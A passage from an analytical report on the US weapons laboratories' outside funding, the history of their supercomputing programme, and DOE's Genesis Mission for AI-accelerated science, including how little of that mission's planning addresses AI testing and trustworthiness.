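| Energy and other DOE programmes | 65 | 93 | 175 |
| Outside sponsors | 278 | 440 | 1,405 |
| Total | 5,264 | 3,255 | 4,969 |
| Outside share | 5% | 14% | 28% |

The outside shares are slightly lower than those given earlier because these totals include large construction projects.

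Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a watchdog group, estimates in *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* that outside sponsors will provide $1.6 billion, or 28.7 percent of Sandia's total funding, in fiscal year 2027. That percentage is consistent with DOE's request of $3.98 billion for the laboratory. But the $1.6 billion is a guess based on past years, and the share would be 26 percent if sponsors paid only what they paid in 2025.

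Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* puts the outside share of Los Alamos's funding at 3.57 percent and the amount at $225 million, but these figures don't quite agree. Added to DOE's request of $6.75 billion, $225 million would be 3.2 percent of the total, and a 3.57 percent share would need about $250 million. The actual amount in 2025 was $278 million, which would make the share about 4 percent. On any of these figures, Sandia's outside share is at least six times that of Los Alamos.

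### Why Sandia has so many more customers

Sandia took the lead in work for outside sponsors, even though Livermore was the most threatened laboratory. By 1993 Sandia had lost only 15 percent of its weapons research funding, while Livermore had lost a third, and the Galvin task force wanted to shrink Livermore. The National Academies found that Sandia was still ahead about two decades later. Fear for survival might help to explain why Livermore has more outside work than Los Alamos, but not why Sandia has more than both.

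A better explanation is that other agencies can use more of what Sandia makes. The armed forces need electronics, sensors and radars for many purposes besides nuclear weapons, while few customers need thermonuclear explosives designed. Los Alamos also runs a large plutonium factory, which lowers the share of its budget that comes from outside sponsors, but even in dollar terms Sandia earned five times as much from such sponsors as Los Alamos did.

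If laboratory managers had taken outside work only to keep weapons skills in use, they should have let it shrink when weapons work recovered. In 2014 Sandia spent about $1 billion on weapons and about as much on everything else. By 2025 weapons funding had tripled to $3 billion, and outside sponsors alone were paying $1.4 billion. Inflation explains some of the increase, and the older figures are rough, but there is no sign that Sandia gave up its outside customers to staff the weapons programme.

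This counts against the skills account as a full explanation of Sandia's behaviour. It fits premise 1 better, since managers who want a larger and more independent laboratory would keep both kinds of work. It also fits the simpler explanation that the sponsors liked the work and kept ordering it. The skills account is more convincing on recruitment. Laboratory leaders told the National Academies that essentially everyone they had hired for basic research had spent some time on the core mission. If so, outside and civilian projects could keep supplying people to the weapons programme without ever shrinking.

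### The proposed cut to climate research

Civilian research is more exposed to budget cuts than security work. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut the Office of Science's biological and environmental research programme from $854 million to $396 million. *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, found that the plan would remove climate research and emphasise computing, AI, quantum science, fusion and critical minerals. The programme's funding for the weapons laboratories would fall by a much greater proportion than its total budget. These are the laboratories' figures in millions of dollars.

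| Laboratory | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 40.4 | 39.3 | 3.6 |
| Livermore | 33.0 | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Sandia | 15.9 | 16.9 | 3.2 |
| Total | 89.4 | 85.7 | 12.9 |

The total would fall by 85 percent in one year, compared with 54 percent for the whole programme. The fall is probably larger at these laboratories because they now do more climate modelling than biology, though the budget tables don't separate the two.

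Congress has refused a similar cut before. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested $395 million for the programme, down from $900 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025). The House of Representatives proposed $790 million, and the law signed in January 2026 provided $854 million.

The same thing may be happening again. Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026) reported that the House Appropriations Committee recommended $800 million for fiscal year 2027, including $370 million for Earth and environmental science, and expressed support for modelling the Earth system. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, found that the Senate's figures for most civilian research accounts are close to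 the previous year's. The two chambers have not agreed on a final law, and the government is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December 2026, so the laboratories still don't know what they will get.

The cut would hurt the climate scientists far more than the laboratories. The three laboratories would lose $73 million for environmental research, but the same request would give them $3 billion more for weapons, about 40 times as much. NNSA's spending there on countering nuclear terrorism and proliferation would also rise by 29 percent, to $341 million.

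### How far other work changed the laboratories

Security work for other sponsors changed Sandia the most. Outside sponsors provide more than a quarter of the laboratory's funding. Laser enrichment might have changed Livermore in a similar way if USEC had built its plant. Lasers did become central to Livermore, but weapons funding pays for most of them. Climate modelling and genetics gave the laboratories scientific standing without changing their main work. Climate work, for example, accounts for very little of Livermore's budget.

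Premise 1 explains the larger projects better than the smaller ones. Livermore pursued a huge market in uranium fuel and promoted a fusion plant before it had a customer, and Sandia kept its outside sponsors after its weapons budget recovered. But money can't fully explain three decades of climate research that brought in about 1 percent of Livermore's budget. Livermore may have done this work partly because it attracts good scientists, though explaining every small project this way would make the premise impossible to disprove.

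Climate research could provide a better test if Congress ever accepts the cut. Livermore would then have to decide whether to keep its climate scientists at its own expense. Its budget for research it chooses itself is several times what it would lose, but such projects normally have to end within three years. If Premise 1 is right, managers would move most of the scientists to work that has a paying sponsor. The administration's request would fund some of that work by tripling Livermore's funding from the Office of Science's computing programme to $9.7 million.

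## Supercomputing, from simulating weapons to exascale

Weapons funding also pays for the laboratories' largest computers. Designers have used computers since 1945, when they ran hydrogen bomb calculations on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. After nuclear testing ended, computing grew from an aid to design into a large programme of its own, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which began in 1996.

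### Why the end of testing called for faster computers

The designers of the weapons in service in the 1990s had worked on computers that did between several million and a few billion operations a second. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999) addresses why maintaining the same weapons would require a vastly faster machine. Earlier designers needed less computing power partly because key components were so symmetrical that a one- or two-dimensional model could represent the whole component. They also didn't have to model all the physics, because a test would settle any doubt, and new weapons replaced old ones before they wore out.

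Designers also used tests to correct the software. If a simulation disagreed with a test, they adjusted it until the two matched, and could then trust it for similar weapons in similar conditions. *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, explains that this method no longer worked for an ageing stockpile that nobody could test. The three ran Livermore's weapons computing programme in succession, so they know it well and are proud of it.

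Ageing can also make a weapon less symmetrical. A two-dimensional simulation assumes that a round part is the same all the way round, so it would represent a small crack on one side as a groove around the whole part. Engineers need three-dimensional simulations to model the crack's actual shape.

Like a climate model, the simulation works cell by cell. It tracks moving material, heat and nuclear reactions in up to billions of cells. *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003), a study by the JASON group of scientific advisers, notes that radiation and neutrons multiply the work because the software has to track many directions and energies in every cell. Halving the width of each cell usually increases the work sixteenfold, because it creates eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long.

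DOE based its target speed on calculations that designers were already running. According to GAO, some two-dimensional runs took up to 500 hours on a Cray YMP, an older supercomputer. A three-dimensional version would be 1,000 times larger, and better physics could make it another 100,000 times larger. DOE extrapolated from these estimates that it needed 100 trillion operations a second, or 100 teraflops, to finish the largest runs within several days.

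The estimate was rough, and the 100-teraflop target covered only part of it. GAO described a 100-teraflop machine as 10,000 times more powerful than the computers the weapons' designers had used. If the Cray was typical of those computers, the three-dimensional run would take about 50 hours (500 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000), which meets the requirement. With the full allowance for better physics, it would take 5 million hours, or nearly 600 years. So 100 teraflops, which Livermore called "entry-level", was enough to begin simulating weapons in three dimensions.

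DOE wanted this speed by 2004, while designers with test experience were still available to check the results. That was ten years ahead of the computer industry's plans, according to Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998).

### The machines

The table lists the programme's first machine, ASCI Red at Sandia, and the main machines at Livermore. Speeds are theoretical peaks in teraflops, and costs are in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from McCoy and colleagues, who give no price for some machines. The description of ASCI Red's purpose comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*.

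| Machine | Year | Speed | Cost | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1996–97 | 1.8 | 55 | Develop three-dimensional models to evaluate the stockpile without tests |
| Blue Pacific | 1998 | 3.9 | – | Simulate a weapon's first stage in three dimensions |
| White | 2000–01 | 12.3 | about 100 | Simulate the second stage, then a whole weapon |
| Purple | 2005 | 93 | under 150 | Simulate a whole weapon at entry-level detail |
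| Blue Gene/L | 2005 | 360, later 596 | about 60 | Model materials atom by atom and try out a low-power design |
| Sequoia | 2011–12 | 20,000 | – | Run many smaller simulations to measure uncertainty |
| Sierra | 2018 | 125,000 | – | Run detailed three-dimensional simulations routinely |
| El Capitan | 2024 | over 2,000,000 | about 600 | Make such simulations standard in design and assessment |

A million teraflops is an exaflop, so El Capitan is an "exascale" machine.

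One of Livermore's first simulations of a whole weapon, run on the White supercomputer in 2001, took 39 days on 1,024 processors. Purple came close to the 100-teraflop target a year late. But designers could not use three-dimensional simulations routinely until about 2020, on Sierra, which was 1,250 times as fast as DOE had originally asked for.

In 1995 DOE expected to spend $1.7 billion on the programme in fiscal years 1996 to 2001. By 1999 it expected to spend $2.9 billion over the same years. The computers accounted for only $70 million of the $516 million it requested for 1999. Much of the rest was for writing software, storing and displaying results, and running the existing computing centres.

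### Speed before checking

DOE's 1999 request also included $152 million to develop simulation software and $13 million for "verification and validation", which means checking that the software calculates correctly and that its results match reality. Verification and validation made up 2.5 percent of the request and was new that year, the programme's fourth. That share understates the total effort, because other budgets paid for the experiments that provided data for the checks.

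McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that in the early years the software teams largely stopped improving the physics so that they could reproduce existing abilities in three dimensions as fast as possible. Congress had provided generous funding and expected quick results, and officials accepted that improvements in quality might sometimes have to wait. GAO found the programme's records so poor that it was difficult to tell which of its hundreds of milestones the laboratories had met.

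The laboratories later put more effort into checking their simulations. On Sequoia, designers could run thousands of moderately sized simulations with slightly different inputs and see how much the results varied. This helped them estimate the uncertainty, U, for the yearly assessment of the weapons.

This is a useful precedent for AI. The sponsor was in a hurry and paid first for speed, as one would expect from premises 3 and 4 of the incentive argument. Later, the need for a yearly judgement made careful checking worth paying for.

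### How the case for the machines changed

The programme's official purpose was to replace tests. DOE established it "to provide nuclear weapons simulation and modeling capabilities", according to its programme plan (ASCI, 2003).

Livermore had wanted a large computing programme before DOE did. Its computing centre had shrunk from 225 staff in 1989 to 132 in 1992. Late that year, scientists proposed a "Numerical Test Site" to the laboratory's senior managers, a name that alluded to the Nevada Test Site. They argued in their introductory slide that the site would "reestablish LLNL as the premier institution" for projects too big for universities or industry, and that the chance to get funding would not last long. DOE took up the idea after Victor Reis arrived in 1993.

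Scientific leadership became the main public argument in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator, a climate research machine that cost about $600 million, ran the standard speed test almost five times as fast as White. Politicians in Washington were alarmed, and a Senate staffer spent a day at Livermore questioning managers about the failure. The laboratory regained first place in November 2004 with the first section of Blue Gene/L, which cost about $20 million. Blue Gene/L could not handle as wide a range of problems as the Japanese machine, but McCoy and colleagues recall that this made no political difference.

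The technical goal was also becoming less definite. By its second decade the programme had dropped "Initiative" from its name, becoming ASC, and described its aim as "enhanced predictive capability". Unlike a first three-dimensional simulation, this goal can never be completed. McCoy and colleagues write that predictive simulation "lacks a clearly demarcated destination."

Around 2010, DOE officials gained a new argument when Chinese supercomputers reached the top of the world rankings. They began planning for exascale machines. On 29 July 2015, President Obama signed an executive order creating the National Strategic Computing Initiative. According to McCoy and colleagues, the order's aims were economic competitiveness, scientific discovery and national security, so weapons were now only one part of the case.

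DOE's main response was the Exascale Computing Project, in which the three weapons laboratories worked with three civilian ones on applications, software, hardware and complete machines. The wider exascale effort cost about $4 billion. The project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* credits its hardware programmes with technologies needed to "deliver exascale computing capability to the nation", wording that makes speed itself sound like the goal.

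The weapons programme nearly went without an exascale machine. In early 2018, NNSA's five-year plan did not include enough money for one. When Energy Secretary Rick Perry visited Livermore that March, he asked how the programme that had done so much to create supercomputing could be uninterested. The laboratory replied that it could not buy the machine without harming critical weapons work. Perry asked for a budget that would allow it. Livermore's managers calculated that they needed about $500 million more over five years, and DOE provided part of it. McCoy and colleagues think El Capitan would very likely have fallen short of exascale if Perry had not raised the issue.

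AI is the latest reason for building large computers. In November 2025 DOE announced the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and promised a platform to connect "the world's best supercomputers, AI systems, and next-generation quantum systems", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The announcement also mentions the safety and reliability of the stockpile, alongside energy, quantum research and new materials.

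### Why the same machines can run AI

Purple used roughly 4 megawatts of electricity to provide about 100 teraflops. At that rate Sierra would have needed 5,000 megawatts, as much as several large power stations produce, but it used less than 12 megawatts. General progress in chips explains some of the difference, and graphics processing units (GPUs) explain much of the rest.

A GPU contains many small processors that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw images, which requires repeating the same calculation for millions of dots. It can also run weapons simulations, which repeat much the same calculation for millions of cells, and handle neural network training, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers.

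The weapons programme played a small part in making GPUs useful for AI. ASCI paid for graphics research at Stanford University, where a student named Ian Buck developed a language for programming GPUs. He then joined the chipmaker Nvidia and helped develop CUDA, software for running general calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. AI researchers later adopted CUDA widely.

Weapons software was harder to adapt. Los Alamos tried accelerator chips first, on its Roadrunner computer. In 2008 Roadrunner became the first machine to sustain a thousand teraflops, but the weapons software written for it never went into regular use. Livermore's teams spent about a quarter of their programming effort over four years preparing for Sierra's GPUs. Afterward, large weapons simulations ran about ten times faster than on the same number of conventional units. Two-dimensional simulations, which still made up much of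 the work, typically ran only two or three times faster.

Simulations can also supply training data. A team runs a simulation thousands of times with different inputs, then trains a neural network to predict the output. The network is much faster than the simulation, but it also learns the simulation's mistakes and may be badly wrong about a weapon unlike any in its training data.

Livermore has used AI and simulation together to speed up antibody design. In December 2021, the available antibody treatments stopped working against Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. Livermore's team used AI models to propose changes to a commercial antibody, and simulations and other models to predict how well each version would work. With access to a large part of Sierra, the researchers finished the redesign in less than three weeks. Experiments then tested the predictions and confirmed that the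 best designs restored the treatment's potency.

### Precision, and a market that serves AI first

Chips designed for AI may become less suitable for weapons simulations. Weapons software generally needs 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Developers can train neural networks with 16-bit numbers, which hold about three, because small rounding errors usually do little harm.

Rounding errors can build up over the many steps of a simulation. Suppose the pressure in a cell starts at 1,000 and should rise by 0.1 in each of 10,000 steps, ending at 2,000. A computer that keeps only three digits rounds 1,000.1 back to 1,000 every time, so the pressure never rises. Programmers have ways around this simple case, but they would have to find and fix every such problem in very large codes.

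In 2021 Congress asked the National Academies to study what NNSA should do after exascale. The resulting report, *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), found considerable uncertainty about whether the new lower-precision chips would be useful for NNSA's work. Processors also spent much of their time waiting for data from memory, so arithmetic speed was often not the main limit. The committee concluded that NNSA could not simply continue the strategy of the previous 30 years.

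NNSA also had less influence over the market. In the 1990s it could build on the direction the industry was already taking. By 2023 cloud companies were spending far more than NNSA on chips for AI and other commercial work, and they kept many of their best designs for their own use. They also competed for the same staff and paid better. One company was assembling all the US exascale machines. IBM, which had built most of Livermore's earlier supercomputers, withdrew from the field after losing the El Capitan contract, and McCoy and colleagues worry that only two companies may be left to bid for the next machine.

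The National Academies expected AI to complement conventional simulation in weapons work. They thought NNSA could not dismiss AI or abandon its existing methods. They also wanted more research into AI whose results weapons scientists could trust. Since then, AI has advanced quickly and El Capitan has entered service. Congress has also begun to fund AI in the weapons programme directly. A 2025 law gave NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That was only 3 percent of what NNSA received under the law.

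More use of AI would make NNSA's needs more like those of other buyers, which would ease the problem with chips but not remove it. Weapons scientists would still need precise simulations to check a neural network's output. Buying only the machines that are best for AI could make AI surety harder.

### How much computing was enough

The best outside evidence that the laboratories' work requires more computing power, and that they are not just looking for uses for it, comes from Schwitters and colleagues. In 2003 they found that demand for time on the weapons computers was twice the supply, and judged that distinct technical requirements supported that demand. They expected the most demanding jobs to need 1,000 teraflops within ten years and more after that.

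But they did not accept every request. Some of the demand came from Cold War assumptions about what a weapon must survive on its way to a target, such as enemy defensive missiles, and they wanted NNSA to review those assumptions. They also found that the software ran at only 0.5 to 15 percent of the machines' peak speed. This was normal for scientific computing, but it meant better software could reduce the need for new hardware.

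There is evidence on the other side too. Nextgov's *GAO* (1998) reported that DOE's 42 supercomputers ran at 59 percent of capacity on average while the department planned to buy five more. But these included machines outside the weapons programme, and spare capacity on small computers doesn't help someone who needs a very large one. McCoy and colleagues make a more telling admission when they call ASCI "an opportunity to grow funding rapidly" in case Congress later lost interest.

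One episode on Purple supports both views. Soon after the machine entered classified service, the head of the programme in Washington wanted an eye-catching achievement and asked Livermore's software teams to produce one. They chose to simulate the start of thermonuclear burning in a weapon's first stage in unprecedented detail, but only in two dimensions. The results were intriguing enough for NNSA to launch a national research effort. Later three-dimensional simulations showed that some of the effects were much weaker than they had appeared, which was a good technical reason to want a faster computer.

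The need for three-dimensional simulation is good evidence of a purpose that kept requiring more capability, at least up to Sierra.

The case for El Capitan's exact size is weaker. NNSA had ranked other weapons work above an exascale machine until Perry intervened, and national prestige was a large part of his argument. The laboratories had also changed how they set targets. DOE had derived the 100-teraflop goal, however roughly, from a problem designers needed to solve, but Livermore later expressed its requirements for Sequoia largely as multiples of Purple's performance, and those for El Capitan as multiples of Sierra's.

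This history supports premise 1 more strongly than the industrial agreements did, because Livermore proposed the work before its sponsor asked for it and used foreign competition to protect its funding. But computing, unlike the industrial work, lasted because weapons managers needed the results.

The National Academies suggested a better way to set the next target, which is to judge a machine by whether it can finish in days a calculation that now takes a year of computer time. Their committee included a former director of Los Alamos and a former head of computing at Livermore, so its view that NNSA needs more computing is not entirely independent. Still, such a target would require NNSA to name the calculation and explain why it needs the answer sooner.

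## AI for science and the Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up American research with AI, and DOE chose 297 projects in the mission's first year. The mission is a good test of premise 3, that money and standing in AI go mainly to acceleration, because DOE has published a list of what it wants AI to do and announced which teams it will fund.

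### From laboratory meetings to an executive order

In 2019, three of DOE's civilian laboratories, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, held a series of meetings with scientists about what AI could do for research. Rick Stevens, who ran computing at Argonne, helped lead them. He was later an architect of a DOE plan called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST, according to AIP's June 2024 news report *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction*.

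David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, announced FASST that May, asking his audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry" (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, 2024). DOE published a roadmap in July, and a bipartisan bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported. Congress did not provide that money. FASST never got past the planning stage, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

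The Trump administration then took up the idea. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investing in AI for science (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Executive Order 14363 followed on 24 November (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Trump compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. DOE reorganised the same month and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum under Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science (McKenzie, *New fusion office created in DOE restructuring*). Gil also directs the mission.

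### Who wanted it

Laboratory scientists were promoting AI for science years before the White House adopted it, and much of the Genesis Mission's content also came from the laboratories. The Institute for Progress found that DOE drew its list of research challenges largely from projects already under way at its 17 laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that some of the first awards, in December 2025, went to programmes that DOE had opened to applicants in 2024.

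This seems to fit the survival explanation, since the work found a new sponsor after the first one failed to fund it. But it also fits the explanation that a new administration wanted quick results and DOE had a plan ready. The two explanations are hard to separate because DOE's own officials promoted the idea under both presidents.

The evidence is weaker for the three weapons laboratories. Stevens worked at Argonne, and the 2019 meetings took place at civilian laboratories. Nothing in this history resembles Livermore's "Numerical Test Site" of 1992, a computing programme that the laboratory worked out before DOE wanted one. The weapons laboratories competed for Genesis money once DOE offered it, which shows that their scientists wanted the work but not that their directors had campaigned for it.

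Within about a week of the order, NNSA asked for outside ideas on "transformational AI capabilities for national security". Companies mostly joined later, as partners that supply computing and AI models in return for access to DOE's data and expertise. They had an obvious interest in the programme, but the fact that they joined it is not evidence that they started it.

### How the mission works

Genesis centres on a shared computing system that the order calls the American Science and Security Platform. It is supposed to give researchers access to DOE's supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one place. One part of it, the American Science Cloud, will host models and data for scientists inside and outside DOE. Four laboratories shared $40 million to build the cloud, and Argonne received $30 million to lead a group developing AI models that improve themselves.

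Under one DOE proposal for weapons materials, computer simulations would first screen many possible materials. Robotic laboratories would make and test the most promising ones, and the results would be fed back into the simulations to improve their predictions. Software would then assemble the evidence engineers need before they approve a material. DOE also wants AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to invent and test new ways of purifying plutonium and give scientists only the best options. It expects this to reduce months of work to days.

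The order gave DOE 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges, 90 days to list the computers it could use and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that DOE published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. They range from cheaper nuclear reactors to a unified account of particle physics and cosmology.

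DOE invited applications in March. First-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 pay for nine months of work, and larger second-phase awards last three years. Six DOE offices ran the competition, including the Office of Science and the offices for nuclear energy and environmental clean-up (Stephenson 2026, *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report*), but NNSA was not one of them.

In July DOE announced 278 awards. Universities lead 168, DOE and NNSA laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. In October DOE added 12 second-phase projects worth $159 million and six small ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis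 Mission Awards* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297, although the announced awards add up to 296. By then DOE had started to call AI "Super Intelligence". One of the October projects, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a detailed simulation of a fusion device to help run the real one.

### Whether anyone could tell that productivity had doubled

DOE's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order does not include this target. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year, but that growth would be hard to check because DOE has not said what it will measure or what baseline it will use.

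When a member of Congress asked Gil in December 2025 how he would judge the mission, he named AI computing capacity, the size and readiness of the datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. Only the models' problem-solving ability comes close to measuring results. None of the four measures productivity, so a laboratory could do well on all of them while producing no more science per dollar than before.

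Gil also told Congress that AI models were already 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems at some tasks, but speeding up one task does much less for a whole project. If a simulation takes a fifth of a project's time, making it 1,000 times faster shortens the project by only about 20 percent. To halve the total time, AI would have to speed up other slow parts too, which may include building equipment or waiting for approval. This is one reason the robotic laboratories matter to the plan.

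Counting results that later fail can overstate how much AI raises productivity. Suppose a laboratory approves 10 new alloys a year for $10 million, and one of them later fails in use. With AI it approves 20 for the same money, but eight of those fail. Its productivity has doubled if one counts approvals, but the number of sound alloys has risen by only a third, from 9 to 12. Managers would have little reason to test the AI unless their target counted only sound alloys. The order requires DOE to report yearly on "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", and a publication counts whether or not its result holds up.

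A fairer test would set a goal in advance and compare how much time and money similar teams need to reach it with and without AI. DOE could randomly choose which teams get the AI tools, at least for small projects. A few of the challenges already have numerical targets that would suit this test. DOE wants AI to cut reactor construction schedules at least in half and reactor operating costs by more than half, and to make decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster.

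The Institute for Progress wants many more targets of this kind. Its main criticism is that Genesis has too many goals, 26 compared with the Manhattan Project's one. The invitation to apply for awards listed 21 topics that only partly match those goals. DOE also hasn't decided whether the platform is mainly a tool for meeting those goals or a service for all scientists. The two uses would require different designs. The think tank advised DOE to choose a handful of challenges in fields where government has an advantage, such as basic science and classified research, and wanted Congress to provide more money if DOE did so.

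The paper also explains why DOE might find it hard to shorten the list. Different laboratories work on different challenges, so a shorter list would leave some with less, and their members of Congress might oppose the programme. Under stockpile stewardship, DOE dealt with the same problem by giving each weapons laboratory a large project. Having 26 goals is a poor way to get a clear result, but it makes sense for a programme that needs the support of 17 laboratories.

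### What became of trustworthy AI

DOE's published plans changed between 2024 and 2026. MeriTalk listed the four parts of FASST as data, computing, applications, and "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI models and systems". DOE also put "Safe, Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems" in the subtitle of its announcement, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

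The executive order uses forms of "accelerate" six times and never uses "safe", "safety" or "trustworthy". A word count is a crude measure, but the order's reporting requirements have the same emphasis. DOE must report every year on the platform's abilities, users, partners and scientific results, but not on whether anyone tested the AI or what faults they found.

The order does set strict security rules, which require DOE to protect the platform against cyberattacks, follow the rules on classified information and vet everyone who wants access. These requirements cover much of what the weapons laboratories mean by security and use control, but they don't cover safety. Although they might keep a thief away from an AI agent that designs ways to purify plutonium, they wouldn't help an authorised chemist judge whether one of the agent's suggestions could cause an accident.

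The Department of Energy's full list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, allows a closer comparison. For each challenge, a reader can check whether DOE promises that some task will go faster, whether the main purpose is to make AI trustworthy, and whether DOE calls for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) or for records that let people audit what the AI did.

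| Document | Faster results | Trustworthy or tested AI |
|---|---|---|
| FASST roadmap, 2024 | Aims to build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems | One of four parts |
| Executive order, 2025 | Uses forms of "accelerate" six times | No mention of safe or trustworthy AI, but rules on security and access |
| 26 challenges, 2026 | All 26 promise faster work | Main purpose of none, but six call for red-teaming or auditing |

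All six of those challenges belong to NNSA. They concern emergency response, experiments at nuclear facilities, weapons design and production, nuclear proliferation, safety paperwork and nuclear forensics. Also counting challenges that use the words "explainable", "trustworthy" or "human-in-the-loop" would add three civilian ones, on manufacturing, nuclear energy and the design of materials.

Trustworthy AI therefore became less prominent as a separate goal. The comparison is limited because FASST had no budget, so we can't know whether safety, which made up a quarter of the plan, would have received a quarter of the money. The order also directed DOE to look for challenges in fields such as biotechnology and fusion, not in AI itself. But DOE included challenges on data centres and robotic laboratories, which were outside the fields the order named, so it could presumably have included one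 on testing AI.

The NNSA challenges are more encouraging for AI surety than the rest of the list. In one, DOE proposes that AI write safety analyses for hazardous nuclear facilities and cut planning and documentation time by more than half. The aim is to speed up safety paperwork, but DOE adds that moving "faster safely" requires tools for verifying and testing what the AI produces. In the challenge on nuclear emergencies, it calls for "rigorous red-teaming" so that responders can use the system in a real crisis. In both cases DOE treats testing as a condition for using AI in dangerous work, much as weapons managers came to pay for checking their simulations. However, the challenges only describe what DOE wants, and DOE does not say how much of the money should go to testing or what would happen if a system failed.

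### The weapons laboratories' part

Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects announced in July, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). That is 15 percent of that month's laboratory-led awards and about 4 percent of the first year's 297 projects. By this measure, Genesis is mostly a programme for universities and civilian laboratories.

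The measure leaves out most of the weapons work because NNSA did not take part in the competition. Eight of the 26 challenges rely on NNSA's facilities and data. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven about nuclear weapons and national security, and the eighth is the one on weapons materials. NNSA has its own pilot projects outside the competition, called AI for Nuclear Security, and the $115 million that Congress gave it for AI in 2025 is also separate.

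The most ambitious of NNSA's challenges would connect the laboratories that design weapons with the plants that make them. Each proposed design would have a detailed digital model, so engineers could find out early whether a plant could build it and change the design if not. DOE says this would deliver new weapons in "a fraction of the traditional time and cost". This challenge probably affects Livermore more than any other part of Genesis does, although DOE also names the laboratory's software for simulating underground rock in a challenge about oil, gas and geothermal energy.

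NNSA also wants to use AI to turn eight decades of notes, photographs and drawings from nuclear tests into data that computers can use. Designers could then find old results faster and check their simulations, including those based on AI, against more test records.

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Scientific American that AI was "just another way of doing computers" and that nobody in the military proposed letting it launch weapons. He worried more that people would treat AI as an oracle when judging whether an attack was happening. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal scholar who once worked at Livermore, thought faster science could itself be dangerous, for example if biological research revealed how to make a weapon. He suggested spending some of Genesis's resources on cybersecurity and countermeasures. Both objections concern the checks that DOE's list treats as secondary,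 not the use of AI in the laboratories.

### Whose money it is

The executive order provided no money for the Genesis Mission. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that a president can assign responsibilities by executive order but cannot create new funding or legal authority, so the mission would depend on Congress. DOE has since funded the mission from several sources.

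insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported that the first $320 million, awarded in December 2025, came partly from that year's tax and spending law and partly from other DOE funds. The law provided $150 million for civilian work, in addition to NNSA's share. Stephenson, who directs physics research in the Office of Science, reported that DOE would use $293.76 million "in prior and current fiscal year funds" for the 2026 competition. The Institute for Progress concluded that most of the money came from DOE's regular budget, including programmes the Office of Science already funded, or from the laboratories' funds for research they choose themselves.

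In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, spread across about 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). AIP reported that the Defense Department alone expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion later, while DOE's own contribution to the research awards was a little over $250 million. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to AI models.

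The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. Both chambers rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress."

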